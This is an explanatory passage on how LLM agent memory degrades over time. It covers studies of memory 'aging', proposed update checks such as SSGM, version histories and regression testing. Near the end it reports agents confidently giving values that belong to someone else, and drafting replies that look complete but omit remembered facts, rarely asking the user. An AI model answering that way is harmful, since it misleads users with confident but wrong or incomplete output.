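A store can also become less reliable without any single bad entry to remove. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call this aging. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, they tested ten memory systems in more than 400 simulated deployments of 50 to 200 sessions and distinguished four forms of aging. The examples in the table are from 50-session deployments with GPT-6 Luna. In the table, "plain retrieval" means searching the unaltered history.

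| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting the memory drops facts | A memory that consolidated itself lost 97% of the facts tested, and plain retrieval lost none |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Accuracy with plain retrieval fell by 37 points, although the store still held the facts |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | This happened for 54% of changed values with plain retrieval and 4% with the consolidating memory |
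| Maintenance | A change to the system causes losses | Replacing the model cost a summary-based memory another 24% of its stored facts |

No system was best on all four. The consolidating memory usually gave the latest value of the facts it kept, but it lost most facts that never changed. Plain retrieval had the opposite problem. A developer therefore needs to know which form of aging an agent has before choosing a repair.

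A stronger model helps only with the steps the model performs. When the agent wrote its own notes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna reduced the share of lost facts from 76% to 9%. With plain retrieval, interference lowered scores by 37 points with either model, because the search often didn't return the right passage. A newer model can also do worse, as when the consolidating memory lost 30% of its facts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% with Haiku 5.5.

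These faults can build up unnoticed. As similar entries accumulated, the agent with plain retrieval rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The instruction to give only the value probably made the agent less likely to decline.

### Checks before and after an update

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping errors before they enter the store. In its framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), a separate check rejects any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts. The system also keeps a permanent log of raw observations, which it uses to correct its working memory periodically or to roll it back.

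If each update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total error after $T$ updates can reach $T\epsilon$. Correcting the memory every $N$ updates limits it to about $N\epsilon$. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 50, the limit is 20 times lower. This assumes that each correction removes nearly all the accumulated error, which is difficult.

The SSGM paper proposes a design and reports no experiments with it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would slow the agent down and could reject true changes, such as a user's new address. The checks would also miss many errors that contradict nothing in the store. The 45-day note would pass unless the 30-day limit was already a core fact. The similar agreement rule in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* made every model worse.

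A version history is more useful against sudden damage than against small errors. Comparing the lengths of successive versions would have revealed the context collapse in the ACE paper, and the developer could have restored the earlier sheet. Changing "30 days" to "45 days" doesn't alter the length, so to catch that error someone would have to read the differences and know the right number. Restoring an old version of the whole store also discards everything the agent has learned since.

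The agent shouldn't retrieve old versions during ordinary work. In the aging experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that memory systems that kept every version tended to return outdated values. One of them, MemoryOS, did so for about 85% of changed values with both GPT models.

Developers can also run regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of tasks after each update to see whether anything has stopped working. One of MemoRepair's experiments measured how often different checks accepted a replacement they should have rejected. The false-pass rate was 88.6% for format checks alone, 29.8% for regression tests alone, and zero for the full set of checks. The zero may be true by definition, if the full set was also the standard for judging the other checks.

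Chance failures make regression tests harder to use. If an agent fails 9.7% of the tasks it usually solves, as in the WikiTrace experiments, the probability that at least one of 20 such tasks fails after a harmless update is

$$1 - 0.903^{20} \approx 87\%$$

A developer who reversed every update after a single failure, without repeating the failed tasks, would reject most good ones.

The tests should also resemble the agent's real work. Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task depended on a remembered value than when they were asked for it directly. An agent may correctly name the user's gym when asked, but leave the name out when it drafts an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and in only a minority did the agent ask the user for the missing information.
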